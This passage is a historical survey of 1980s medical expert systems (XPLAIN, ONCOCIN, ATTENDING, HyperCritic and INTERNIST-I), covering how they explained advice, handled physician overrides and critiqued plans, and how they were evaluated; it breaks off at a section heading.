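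The same was true of the score for toxicity. The program multiplied its assessment of highly specific signs by 4, moderately specific signs by 2 and non-specific signs by 1, then added the results. The cardiologists Swartout consulted sorted signs into these three classes, and giving more weight to the more specific ones makes sense, but the program contained no reason for these particular weights. I think the size of a dose reduction matters about as much as the reason for it, because the drug's helpful and harmful doses are so close together.

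Swartout acknowledges other gaps in XPLAIN. It could not explain the checks it had made before combining two reductions, although whether two risks add together is a medical question. It also could not indicate how much a recommendation mattered. For example, the program might advise at 11 p.m. that the patient should have no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours would make little difference, but the physician could not learn this from the program.

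As with MYCIN's traces, an explanation could be faithful to the program's reasoning and still be medically wrong. The Writer could have produced both a bad instruction and a convincing reason for it from a false causal link. If nobody knew how a useful treatment worked, there would be no causal chain to enter. XPLAIN stored the kind of support knowledge that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but people still had to supply that knowledge correctly.

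### What it cost to write the reasons down

While building the model, Swartout found a mistake in the old advisor, which had treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When he tried to fit myxedema into the new model, its effect did not add to those of the other conditions, as the model required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema mainly slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculated how fast the drug leaves the body.

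This example is good evidence that writing down reasons can improve a program. The old facility had printed the myxedema step as programmed, and a reader could easily have accepted it, since a lower dose for these patients is sensible. The developer found the error while building the model, so the example doesn't show that a physician would have found it by reading an explanation.

Swartout at first thought that having a computer write the program would make a hard job harder, and he planned to record the reasons for each step by hand. He changed his mind when he found that most of the work lay in representing the medical knowledge well enough to explain it. Once that was done, getting the Writer to use it was relatively easy. He also considered a system that would infer the reasons from an existing program, but it would have needed much the same knowledge and would often have had to guess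 which reason the programmer had in mind.

However, his estimate of the effort is based on a partial program. XPLAIN rewrote the parts of the advisor that anticipated and assessed toxicity, but not the parts that judged whether the drug was helping, adjusted the dose in response, or calculated how fast the drug left the body. Swartout notes that the new version covered only three factors that increase sensitivity. The old one had checked six, although he had come to think two of those, thyroid function and advanced age, did not belong on the list.

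Swartout expected no major conceptual problems in finishing the advisor. He also expected that most of its principles for anticipating drug sensitivity would work for other drugs if developers changed only the domain model. Both expectations seem reasonable, but he had not yet tested them.

In the abstract of the 1983 paper, Swartout claims that XPLAIN "provides superior explanations". His evidence is a set of printed examples from the old and new programs. The new ones clearly read better because they give medical reasons and leave out the bookkeeping, but he does not report showing them to physicians. The 1979 sessions used the old program, with Swartout answering the questions, so they helped him decide what to build but could not test XPLAIN. It remained unknown whether XPLAIN's answers would have helped a physician catch a bad dose.

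### Fitting the explanation to the user

XPLAIN kept bookkeeping out of its explanations by labelling steps according to who would want to read about them. Physicians did not see steps labelled as computer details, but someone maintaining the program could choose to display them. The labels were attached to the general methods, so one label covered all the code that the Writer produced from a method. Swartout left open how the program should decide which view each user needed.

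At Stanford, Wallis and Shortliffe worked on adjusting explanations more finely. The group had found that people seldom used MYCIN's option of adding a number to WHY. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) describes their prototype, which set the level of detail according to users' ratings of their own expertise, from 1 to 10. Like MYCIN, it used rules, certainty factors and backward chaining, but it also recorded which rules ran from cause to effect.

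Their main example explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The system's builders gave each concept in the chain a rating for complexity and another for importance:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at level 3 | Mentioned at level 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No |
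| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The program always mentions the first and last concepts in the chain. It includes an intermediate concept only if its complexity is between the user's expertise level and two points above it. For a user at level 3, that range is 3 to 5, so the only intermediate concept included is high blood calcium. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit by another two points, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium.

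At expertise level 6, the range is 6 to 8. Blood calcium is now too simple to qualify, but a second rule adds any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. Blood calcium has an importance of 8, exactly two points above 6, so the rule includes it.

The published numbers show that this scheme was delicate. At level 7 an importance of 8 is no longer enough, so the explanation would omit blood calcium, the central link in the chain. At level 1 the importance rule would bring in both bone breakdown and urinary calcium, giving a complete beginner a longer and harder explanation than a user at level 3, which can't have been the intention. Wallis and Shortliffe also point out that the same biochemical detail may matter for understanding one disease but not another, which a single fixed rating could not reflect. They hoped that later systems would calculate the ratings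 automatically.

The prototype was better at explaining uncertainty. In another example, the user asks why raised bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are being destroyed. Bilirubin forms when red blood cells break down. The program explains how it gets into the fluid, then adds that it could also have come from the mother's blood after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis (a test that samples the fluid with a needle). This gives the physician two specific things to rule out, instead of the certainty factor MYCIN would have given.

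The program assembled the list of other causes from its rules, but the description of the mechanism was prewritten text. Wallis and Shortliffe stored such text with a rule when they chose not to represent each step of its mechanism separately, so those passages carried the risk Swartout had described. Wallis and Shortliffe demonstrated the prototype with sample dialogues and did not report testing it on physicians or students.

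Swartout also suggested that the program could tell "white lies" to make explanations easier to follow, much as teachers often begin with a simplified account and correct it later. The old Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, whereas the latest version made larger reductions for lower potassium levels. The program could explain the threshold first and the sliding scale afterward. However, a physician who stopped reading after the first part would have a false account of how the program had calculated the patient's dose.

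### Explanation as dialogue

Swartout later moved to the University of Southern California, where he, Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris and others concentrated on what happens after the first explanation. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) cites studies showing that people asking for advice often do not understand the first answer and ask a follow-up question. A program therefore has to remember what it was trying to explain, which MYCIN's question answerer could not do.

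Their framework, Explainable Expert Systems, plans each explanation before printing it. It starts with a goal, such as making sure the user knows a concept or persuading the user to do something. It then chooses from a library of strategies modeled on how people explain things, taking into account what the user probably knows and what has already come up. Just as XPLAIN saved a record of how it designed a program, the newer framework saves the finished plan for each explanation, including its assumptions about the user and the strategies it could have used instead.

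Moore and Paris illustrate this with a program that helps people improve their computer code. It recommends replacing one command with another that works in more situations. To persuade the user, it explains the one difference between the commands that affects how easy the code will be to maintain. It also defines a term in the explanation that this user probably doesn't know. If the user asks a follow-up question, the program can use the saved plan to work out what the question refers to and answer without repeating itself.

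Developers also used the framework to build a program that helped physicians prescribe for patients in a cardiac intensive care unit. Moore and Paris report that many of the same explanation strategies worked across several subjects, but they give no results from the physicians.

They insist that explanations come from the same knowledge the program uses to solve problems, and they reject prewritten text for the reason Swartout gave. But a strategy for persuading the user also determines which facts the explanation mentions. In the programming example, it mentions the difference that favours the recommended change. A physician deciding whether to accept a prescription would also need the facts against it, and an explanation could leave those out even if everything in it were true.

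## ONCOCIN: advice that could be changed in a working clinic

MYCIN's builders had to guess how physicians would react to it on a ward. With their next program they could find out. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy, and from May 1981 physicians at Stanford's oncology clinic used it on a small scale while treating patients. (The name combines oncology, the study and treatment of cancer, with MYCIN.)

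The program was for patients whose chemotherapy was part of an experiment. Nobody yet knew the best treatment for most cancers, so research centres compared treatments under detailed written plans called protocols. They randomly assigned each eligible patient to one of two or more treatments, then recorded how the disease responded and what side effects the drugs caused.

These plans were too long to remember. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, a chapter by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues in the 1984 book, reports that a single protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages and could call for as many as eight to ten drugs, together or in sequence. A major cancer centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. Clinics tried to keep copies at hand, but busy physicians often decided on doses and laboratory tests from memory. As a result, some patients got too little treatment and others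 had avoidable side effects. The research suffered too, because patients did not always receive the treatment under study and the records were often incomplete.

Chemotherapy was an easier subject than antibiotics in one important way, because much of the knowledge was already on paper and the group did not have to get all of it from talking to experts. They took only a month to turn Stanford's most complex protocol, for a lung cancer called oat cell carcinoma, into rules, but did not use it routinely until they had tested it thoroughly. By 1984 the program also covered Hodgkin's disease, the other lymphomas (cancers of the lymphatic system) and breast cancer.

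### Fitting into the clinic's routine

Work began in July 1979 and eventually involved 29 people, including clinicians, computer scientists, statisticians and support staff. One of their first tasks was to study how information moved through the clinic. Programmers then showed mock versions of the program to people with little or no experience of computers and kept revising it in response to their comments until everyone was satisfied.

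The most important decision was to replace a task that physicians already had. At each visit they filled in a flow sheet, a paper form with a column for every appointment, which supplied the data for the experiment. ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen, so physicians typed their entries instead of writing them by hand. It therefore avoided adding a separate task, as MYCIN would have done.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes the thought that went into small details of ONCOCIN's interface. Physicians entered most data on a separate 21-key pad. Its numbers were arranged as on a push-button telephone because more physicians would have used a telephone of that kind than a calculator. The key for moving to the next item was labelled "Next Blank" rather than "Next Field", which would have meant less to anyone used to paper forms.

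To avoid MYCIN's pauses between questions, the group also split the work between two programs that ran at the same time. The Interviewer managed the screen and keyboard while the Reasoner applied the rules in the background, so slow reasoning did not delay typing.

### One visit

On the morning of an appointment, the computer prints a summary sheet for the patient's chart. The sheet lists the diagnosis and stage of the disease, the chemotherapy due that day, and any recent side effects or abnormal laboratory results.

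After examining the patient, the physician goes to a terminal in a central part of the clinic. The screen shows the flow sheet, with columns for past visits and an empty one on the right for today. The physician can fill in the items in any order, correct earlier answers, and leave most items blank. The physician must enter the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation therapy, which largely determine what treatment is safe. White cells fight infection and platelets help blood to clot, and chemotherapy can reduce both.

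An explanation area on the screen shows the range of values the program expects for the item the physician is filling in. Meanwhile, the Interviewer passes the relevant answers to the Reasoner, which combines them with the patient's history and the protocol to form a plan. The plan is usually ready by the time the physician has finished entering data. The recommended doses then appear in today's column, and the explanation area gives a brief justification for the dose at the cursor.

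The physician can accept or change the plan and adjust the tests that the program suggests. A nearby printer then produces a progress note for the physician to check, sign and put in the hospital chart. A printer at the front desk produces a list of tests to order and the date of the next appointment.

All this took 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal, far less than a MYCIN consultation could take. After 30 minutes of training, a physician could use the program alone.

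Letting physicians choose what to enter, and when, also solved the problem that BAOBAB had tackled with typed summaries. A physician with a crucial finding could enter it first, and each number went into a labelled space, so the program did not have to interpret English. This worked because oncologists had already agreed on a form containing nearly everything the program needed, but there was no equivalent form for a patient with an unidentified infection.

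### From a blood count to a dose

The Reasoner used if-then rules much like MYCIN's, but it mixed forward and backward chaining, and any rule could run in either direction.

The order of the main steps came from what the group called control blocks. The one for calculating a dose, in slightly shortened form, goes as follows:

1. Determine the current attenuated (reduced) dose.
2. Determine the units of measurement.
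3. Determine the maximum allowable dose.
4. Determine the route, such as by mouth or into a vein.
5. Determine the number of days of treatment.
6. Compute the dose from the patient's body surface area.

ONCOCIN kept instructions about what to do next in control blocks, separate from the medical rules, and could translate both into English. Clancey had found that MYCIN lacked this separation.

Step 1 involves most of the medical judgment. Rule 75, for example, applies to two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease. If the patient is starting the first cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts do not call for a reduction, the dose is 75% of the previous dose. A physician who saw good blood counts beside a reduced dose might well suspect a mistake. The rule would show that the reduction was due to the aborted cycle, but it doesn't include the medical reason for restarting at 75%.

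Rule 78 is a default that the program tries only if every other method of finding the reduced dose has failed. It covers patients whose blood counts call for a reduction. In its English version, the new dose is the previous dose "attenuated by the minimum of" the attenuation due to low white cells and the attenuation due to low platelets.

Readers could take this in two ways. Suppose the previous dose was 10 mg, to be reduced to 75% based on the white cell count or to 50% based on the platelet count. If "attenuation" means the share of the dose that remains, the minimum is 50% and the patient gets 5 mg. If it means the size of the cut, the minimum is 25% and the patient gets 7.5 mg. The first reading is almost certainly right, since the second would base the dose on the less worrying blood count. The program ran the code, not the English, so it would have calculated the dose correctly either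 way. But someone checking the rule could have misjudged how cautious it was.

The clinic screen showed a brief justification for one dose at a time. When Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues first described the program in *ONCOCIN* (1981), they expected it to eventually justify the intermediate conclusions behind its advice too. There had been some early work on this by 1984.

A short justification may have been enough for most visits, because the physicians specialized in cancer, could see the blood counts on the same screen, and had already agreed to treat the patient under the protocol. If they asked why a blood count called for a lower dose, "because the protocol requires it" was a better answer than it would have been in MYCIN's field. But they could not learn from it whether the protocol was right for an unusual patient.

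### When the physician changed the dose

The group told physicians at clinic meetings and training sessions that they were the "ultimate decision maker" about each patient's care. The program's role was to remind them of complicated details and to collect data. A physician who disagreed with a dose could enter another one, and the program stored the change for later review.

At first, the program also required physicians to give a reason for changing a dose. This was defensible, because a change affected the experiment as well as the patient, and someone analysing the results would want to know why the treatment had departed from the protocol. However, the program required a reason even for trivial changes, such as rounding a dose up or down slightly so that the patient could take a more convenient size of pill.

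Physicians objected, so the project's oncologists worked out a range for each drug within which a change of dose would not matter medically. If the physician's dose fell inside that range, the program no longer requested a reason.

The group's second change was to have the program recommend whatever dose the physician had prescribed at the previous visit, provided that it was within the program's current acceptable range. Without this change, a physician who had adjusted a dose for the patient's convenience might have had to make the same adjustment at every visit. An override therefore had a lasting effect on the advice for that patient, which was not possible in MYCIN, but a dose that had since become unsafe by the protocol's standards would not be carried forward.

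Neither change altered the rules for other patients. Shortliffe and colleagues say the program kept physicians' modifications "available for future review", but they don't describe a regular procedure for using them to correct the knowledge base. Such a record could have been valuable. If most physicians reduced the same drug in the same circumstances, either the rule was wrong, the protocol was hard to follow in practice, or the physicians were making a common mistake. Reviewers could not tell which from a count of overrides alone, which is a good reason to ask physicians why they made a change when it is large enough to matter.

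Interruptions annoyed physicians, as did the demand for reasons. When the Reasoner needed a fact that was not on the standard form, the Interviewer originally interrupted the physician's typing to request it. The group moved these questions to a later part of the flow sheet and let physicians ignore them. This let physicians control the order in which they entered data, but the advice could be less reliable if they skipped the questions.

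### What made physicians use it

The feature that did most to win physicians over may have been automatic progress notes, which had nothing to do with advice. Some users had asked whether ONCOCIN could write these notes, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that when the group added this ability, use of the system "was immediately made more desirable" because physicians no longer had to dictate the notes. They also had a new reason to fill in the form carefully, since the quality of each note depended on what they had entered.

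A data manager trained the physicians to use ONCOCIN, kept the computer's records up to date and was available whenever the system was running. The group considered this role especially crucial and thought the wrong person could make the program seem difficult and unwelcome. Several of the clinic's oncologists had helped design the program and continued to collect their colleagues' suggestions.

Practical problems also limited the program's use. It ran on a computer shared with other researchers and at first was available only three mornings a week, when most of the lymphoma patients came in. It had priority on the machine at those times, which kept it fast. But the computer records of patients who came at other times fell behind, and physicians could not rely on them. The group then made the program available whenever one of its patients had an appointment and added a warning when the computer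 was likely to be slow. Physicians could quit when they saw the warning, but they often chose to wait. This suggests that they tolerated delay better when they knew about it in advance and could decide whether to wait, although these physicians had already chosen to sit down at the terminal.

The Stanford group set out to show that a rule-based program with explanations could gain acceptance in a busy clinic, and to a limited extent ONCOCIN did. It is hard to say how much the explanations contributed, because ONCOCIN differed from MYCIN in nearly every other respect too: it was faster, replaced a form, wrote notes, and had someone nearby to help. The published accounts do not describe a clinic that used the same program with its explanation area switched off, which would have been a useful comparison.

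By 1984 the group had formally studied physicians' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of the data, and the quality of treatment decisions, but the chapter gives no figures from these studies. One question was whether physicians recorded more on the screen than they had on paper, even though they could skip most items. If they did record more, the printed note would be at least as likely a cause as the advice.

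The quality of ONCOCIN's advice was also hard to judge. Hickam and colleagues compared its recommendations with the treatment that physicians had actually given. Agreement does not prove that the program was right, because both may have followed a protocol that suited the patient badly. Disagreement is also ambiguous. The physician may have forgotten a detail of the protocol that the program applied correctly, or may have noticed something about the patient that the flow sheet had no space for. Evaluators therefore have to judge the treatments on their merits, preferably without knowing which came from the computer, as the raters did in the meningitis study of MYCIN.

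### Letting the physician propose the plan

Tolerance ranges reduced pointless disagreements between physician and program, but the program still recommended a treatment first, and a physician who wanted something else had to change it. Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983) report in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* that physicians who used ONCOCIN regularly could find it annoying to override the computer in order to prescribe what they had intended all along.

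ONCOCIN's recommendation appeared on the form that the physician had to complete, so a physician who disagreed had to remove the computer's answer from an official record and, for a large change, give a reason. With MYCIN, a physician who disagreed could have walked away from the terminal and written a prescription. Physicians using ONCOCIN had the final word, but overriding the recommendation took an extra step.

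Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN to critique the physician's treatment plan. The physician enters a plan first, then the program works out its own without displaying it and compares the two. It explains any important differences and does not interrupt if there are none. The physician can still ask for a recommendation.

The difficult part of critiquing a treatment plan is deciding which differences matter. Two plans for the same patient may differ in a dozen numbers, and listing them all would be as tiresome as the old demands for justification. Langlotz and Shortliffe's method, hierarchical plan analysis, compares the decisions in each plan level by level, from the general approach down to details such as the dose of one drug.

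Suppose a physician postpones chemotherapy for a week, and the program would have given four drugs today. Comparing the two plans line by line would produce four disagreements, one for each dose. Comparing them from the top down finds a single disagreement, about whether to treat the patient today, which accounts for all four differences in dose. The critique can then focus on the blood count or side effect that bears on that decision. If both plans use the same four drugs and one dose differs by the amount in one pill, the plans agree at the higher levels and the difference is too small to mention.

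Critiquing gives the physician more control over the conversation and removes the need to override anything. The physician also has to commit to a plan before seeing the computer's, so the two opinions are more independent than if the physician had merely approved a number already on the screen.

Critiquing, however, requires physicians to produce a plan before getting any help, and the group built ONCOCIN because physicians could not remember 40 to 60 pages of instructions. A physician who knows the protocol well can produce a plan in a moment, but for one who has to look it up, this could take longer than checking a recommendation. The option of asking for advice is therefore essential, and the same physician might reasonably use both modes on the same morning.

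A physician may also take a critiquing program's silence to mean that the plan is sound, when it means only that the plan is close to what the program would have recommended. If both miss the same problem, the program will make no comment. The tolerance for small differences also matters more in a critique. A range that was too wide would hide a difference altogether, whereas in the original version it only spared the physician a question and left the recommended dose on the screen for comparison.

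### What the rules did not represent

By 1985 the group had found that the knowledge base lacked the structure needed for critiquing. Its rules could calculate a treatment, but they did not represent the protocol as an organised plan that the program could compare with someone else's. This became one reason to redesign the system.

The published rules suggest what the trouble was. Rule 75 refers to the first cycle after an aborted cycle but does not describe the course of treatment to which these cycles belong. Rule 78 compares two reductions and produces a number. The control blocks list the general steps for calculating a dose, regardless of the protocol's aim. These rules and steps are adequate for working out what to give the patient today. To comment intelligently on a physician's plan, a program also has to identify the kind of departure involved, such as a delay in the planned course,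 a different drug for the same purpose, or a smaller dose of the same drug.

Clancey and Swartout had faced a similar problem when they tried to teach from a program's rules or justify its doses. Langlotz and Shortliffe's task was harder in one respect, because they had to make sense of the physician's plan rather than the program's own, and that plan might contain steps for which the program had no rule.

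### Fields without a protocol

ONCOCIN's physicians had agreed in advance to follow a written plan, which helped the program in ways that might not carry over to the rest of medicine. The agreement gave them a reason to want reminders. The plan also gave the program a standard that did not depend on the programmers' opinions, so when a physician disagreed with the program, the physician could compare both recommendations with the plan.

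ONCOCIN could often justify its advice by citing the protocol. MYCIN had no such standard, and even the specialists who rated its meningitis prescriptions split evenly over one of them. A program that critiqued physicians in that field would have needed to explain its medical reasons, because a physician who disagreed could reasonably have regarded its comment as one more opinion.

Even cancer treatment protocols lacked specific guidance where advice would have been most useful. Shortliffe and colleagues give two examples from the lymphoma protocols. One rule was to refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic if there was evidence that the disease had spread. Another was that if the drug vincristine caused significant toxicity, the physician should consider substituting Velban. The first rule left the decision to the clinic, and the second didn't specify when to switch drugs. Physicians therefore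 handled unusual problems in their own ways, which was another source of variation in the experiments.

Other research centres had encoded much of their protocols with simpler programming methods, because most of the instructions were close to a fixed procedure. The Stanford group justified its more elaborate approach partly by the exceptions to this. Shortliffe and colleagues note in the 1981 paper that ONCOCIN's first version contained only what was in the protocols. The oncologists on the team later added some of their own judgments about unusual situations.

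This was much slower than encoding a document. The group call it arduous and say it needs "an enthusiastic community of collaborating physicians". They had one at Stanford, but a clinic that bought the finished program might not. They also expected that rules for such cases would eventually have to express uncertainty. ONCOCIN had worked without certainty factors because the protocols usually specified what to do. A physician who disagreed with one of the new rules would be disagreeing with the judgment of the oncologists who wrote it.

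The practical lessons were easier to transfer to other specialties. A program could use an existing form, let physicians fill it in as they liked, print their notes, and stop asking them to justify changes that made no difference. The group hoped to move ONCOCIN to single-user workstations and try it outside Stanford, where physicians would not have helped design it.

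## ATTENDING and QMR: starting from the physician's own plan or hypothesis

Langlotz and Shortliffe had to add critiquing to a program that already gave advice. Around the same time, Perry Miller, who taught anaesthesiology at Yale, designed a program called ATTENDING solely for critiquing. In American teaching hospitals, an attending is a senior physician who supervises residents, the doctors in specialist training. Attendings listen to residents' plans and point out what could go wrong.

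An anaesthetist gave ATTENDING the patient's medical problems, the planned surgery and a proposal for giving the anaesthetic. The program compared the proposal's risks for that patient with those of other approaches and wrote a critique in English prose.

### ATTENDING: one risk against another

In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Perry Miller (1983) describes the central task as identifying, assessing and discussing the relevant risks and the trade-offs between them. A made-up case shows why trade-offs matter so much in anaesthesia. A patient with asthma breaks an ankle soon after a large meal and needs surgery that evening. Food from the stomach could get into the lungs under a general anaesthetic, so the anaesthetist plans to put the patient to sleep quickly and pass a breathing tube into the windpipe at once.

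The tube keeps food from the meal out of the lungs, but in someone with asthma it can make the airways tighten. Deepening the anaesthetic first would make this less likely but leave the lungs unprotected for longer. Ketamine, which puts patients to sleep and relaxes the airways, would help, but it makes the heart work harder, which could be dangerous if the patient also has heart disease. A spinal injection would avoid the tube, but it can lower the blood pressure, and if it fails the patient will need a general anaesthetic anyway.

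A program that recommended the spinal injection might give good advice, but an anaesthetist who preferred the tube would learn little from it. A useful critique would start from the plan to use the tube, confirm that it helps keep the patient from inhaling the meal, warn about the asthma, and then suggest ketamine or the spinal injection, with the drawbacks of each.

In *ATTENDING*, his main article on the program, Miller objected that other medical decision systems "in effect attempt to tell a physician what to do". He thought critiquing might be more acceptable to clinicians and might avoid certain social, medical and medicolegal drawbacks. The ankle case shows the medical drawback, since two careful anaesthetists could reasonably choose differently, and a program that names one choice makes the other look like an error. The medicolegal drawback is that a physician who departs from a computer's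 printed recommendation might later have to defend that decision. A critique is less prescriptive, although a printed warning that the physician ignored could look just as bad in court.

ATTENDING was only loosely rule-based. Miller represented anaesthetic practice as a network of decisions, which he called an augmented decision network. A broad choice, such as general or regional anaesthesia, led to narrower ones about technique and drugs, and the risks of each option depended on the patient's problems. A single link, such as "if the patient has asthma, a breathing tube carries a risk of airway spasm", resembles a rule. But ATTENDING compared the physician's chosen route through the network with other routes, using rough judgments of risk instead of calculated probabilities, whereas MYCIN chained rules together to reach a conclusion.

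In 1983 Miller was using the program experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents. This was a sensible place to start, because residents have to practise making plans and expect criticism. An experienced anaesthetist with a full operating list might have had less patience with several paragraphs about a routine case. Miller described the advantages of critiquing as potential.

### HyperCritic: working from the record alone

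Physicians using ATTENDING still had to type in the case and their plan. Johan van der Lei, at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, worked with Mark Musen to try to eliminate the typing. Their program, HyperCritic, commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure, using only data from ELIAS, the computer system where the practitioners already kept their patients' records.

In *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, van der Lei (1991) ruled out having the program ask the physician questions. HyperCritic therefore had to work out from the record what the physician had decided before it could critique the decision. It divided critiquing into four kinds of task, concerned with preparing for a treatment, selecting it, monitoring it, and responding to what happened. These general tasks were separate from the medical facts they used, as in NEOMYCIN, which van der Lei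 cites.

The restriction caused a difficulty that a consultation program does not have. Suppose a record shows that the physician stopped one blood-pressure drug and started another. The first drug may have caused a side effect or been too weak, or the patient may have wanted to take fewer pills. If the physician later prescribes the first drug again, a warning would be useful if it had caused a side effect, but pointless if the patient had just wanted fewer pills. Records often omit the reason because the physician remembers it or thinks it obvious, and writes down only the new prescription.

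According to Van der Lei, a critic has to reconstruct the treating physician's mental model of the patient, including what the physician was trying to achieve. A human reviewer can draw on experience of how colleagues think, or telephone them. HyperCritic had only the record entries, which nobody had designed as input for a critic. Van der Lei compares this with using billing data to study how common a disease is, where the researcher has to consider whether payment rules affected the recorded diagnoses. He also raises the possibility that critiquing by computer would require physicians to change how they keep records, which would bring back some of the typing.

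To evaluate HyperCritic, he had general practitioners and specialists review colleagues' records and write their own criticisms. He compared the program's comments with the reviewers' majority opinion and measured how far the reviewers agreed with one another. He separates the limits on the program's performance into those due to the data in the record, the available medical knowledge, and the program itself.

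The second comparison matters because a program can hardly be expected to match the reviewers when they disagree with each other. Even a close match with the majority would be limited evidence that the program's criticisms were right, because the reviewers read the same records as the program. If the treating physician had a reason but had not recorded it, the reviewers and the program might agree on a criticism that the physician could easily have answered.

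### INTERNIST-I: a program that took over the case

ATTENDING and HyperCritic criticised treatment, for which the physician usually has a plan, but in diagnosis the physician may have only a suspicion. A group at the University of Pittsburgh came to favour giving the physician more control over diagnosis after a decade of work on a program designed to carry out the whole diagnosis itself.

In the early 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began the work that led to INTERNIST-I, a program covering all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller (not Perry Miller of Yale) joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program contained profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, the product of 15 person-years of work.

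It did not use MYCIN-type rules. Each disease profile listed the findings that occur with the disease and gave two numbers for each one. *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, expressed how strongly the finding should bring the disease to mind. *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, expressed how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, *import*, also from 1 to 5, belonged to the finding itself and expressed how badly it needed explaining in any patient. The program converted these numbers into points for and against each disease:

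| Value | Finding present and on the profile (evoking strength) | Finding on the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the profile (import) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, shows how the scoring works. Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 2), jaundice (1), and a characteristic abnormality called Mallory bodies in a liver sample (3). These give 10 + 4 + 20 = 34 points. Fever has a frequency of 4 in this disease, and the patient has none, so the program subtracts 15. It subtracts another 10 for a finding of medium importance that the disease does not explain, which leaves a score of 9.

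The program used that number only to measure the gap between rival diseases. It treated two diseases as rivals if one explained everything that the other did. If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, the program concluded that the patient had it. The group chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease by itself. With a smaller gap, the program asked questions to confirm the leader, rule out rivals or separate the closest contenders. After reaching a conclusion, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw a conclusion if later evidence contradicted it.

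Miller and colleagues published a session about a woman over 55 with liver disease. Before the program's first question, the user enters 50 findings that are present and 15 that are absent, all in the program's own vocabulary. The program then lists the findings that fit its leading diagnosis and those it is disregarding, and names two competing diagnoses, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. Its first questions are about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin, and misshapen red blood cells, and the next are about urea in the blood, a test of the kidneys.

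A physician could easily conclude from these that the program suspected kidney disease. According to a comment added to the transcript, it was only checking whether it could rely on a urine test that helps assess the liver. A few lines later, the program concludes that she has chronic active hepatitis without giving reasons. According to the comment there, "it is likely that" the program had nearly reached this diagnosis before asking any questions. Even with expert annotation, the reader gets an inference about why the program stopped when it did, whereas MYCIN would have printed a rule.

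### The 1982 evaluation

The group tested INTERNIST-I on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case an expert discusses a patient at a hospital conference, and a pathologist then gives the diagnosis. The program received only the information available to the expert. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's clinicians | Expert discussants |
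|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, offered as the likeliest possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, while the physicians who had treated the patients found 28 and the discussants found 35. The program made 5 definite diagnoses that were wrong, fewer than the treating physicians' 8 or the discussants' 11.

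This was a remarkable result for such simple arithmetic, but the choice of cases favoured the program. The group went through 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, which covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. That is a fair way to test the program's reasoning, but a physician with a puzzling patient cannot check beforehand that the knowledge base includes the right diagnosis. Miller and colleagues did not intend the study to validate the program for clinical use, and they concluded that it was not reliable enough for that.

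According to the introduction to a reprint of the paper, they also wanted changes that would let the program explain its "thinking" before anyone used it in a clinic. The paper calls INTERNIST-I's handling of explanation "shallow" in a slightly different sense, meaning that the program was poor at deciding which disease had caused which finding. This was its most common failing in the evaluation, with six instances.

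In one case, INTERNIST-I diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain due to liver failure, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. But low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium, which a physician might have needed to treat. A better display could not have solved this problem, because the program's disease profiles did not distinguish what leads to a disease from what results from it.

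The group knew how hard it would be to add the missing causes. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, Randolph Miller (2010) recalls that their first program reasoned from the causes of disease, and they abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. In the 1980s Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, that would have represented causes, timing and severity. Myers grew frustrated with the amount of medical knowledge it needed, remarking that he had already given INTERNIST-I a decade of work and did not have another person-century left in him.

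### Giving up the "Greek Oracle"

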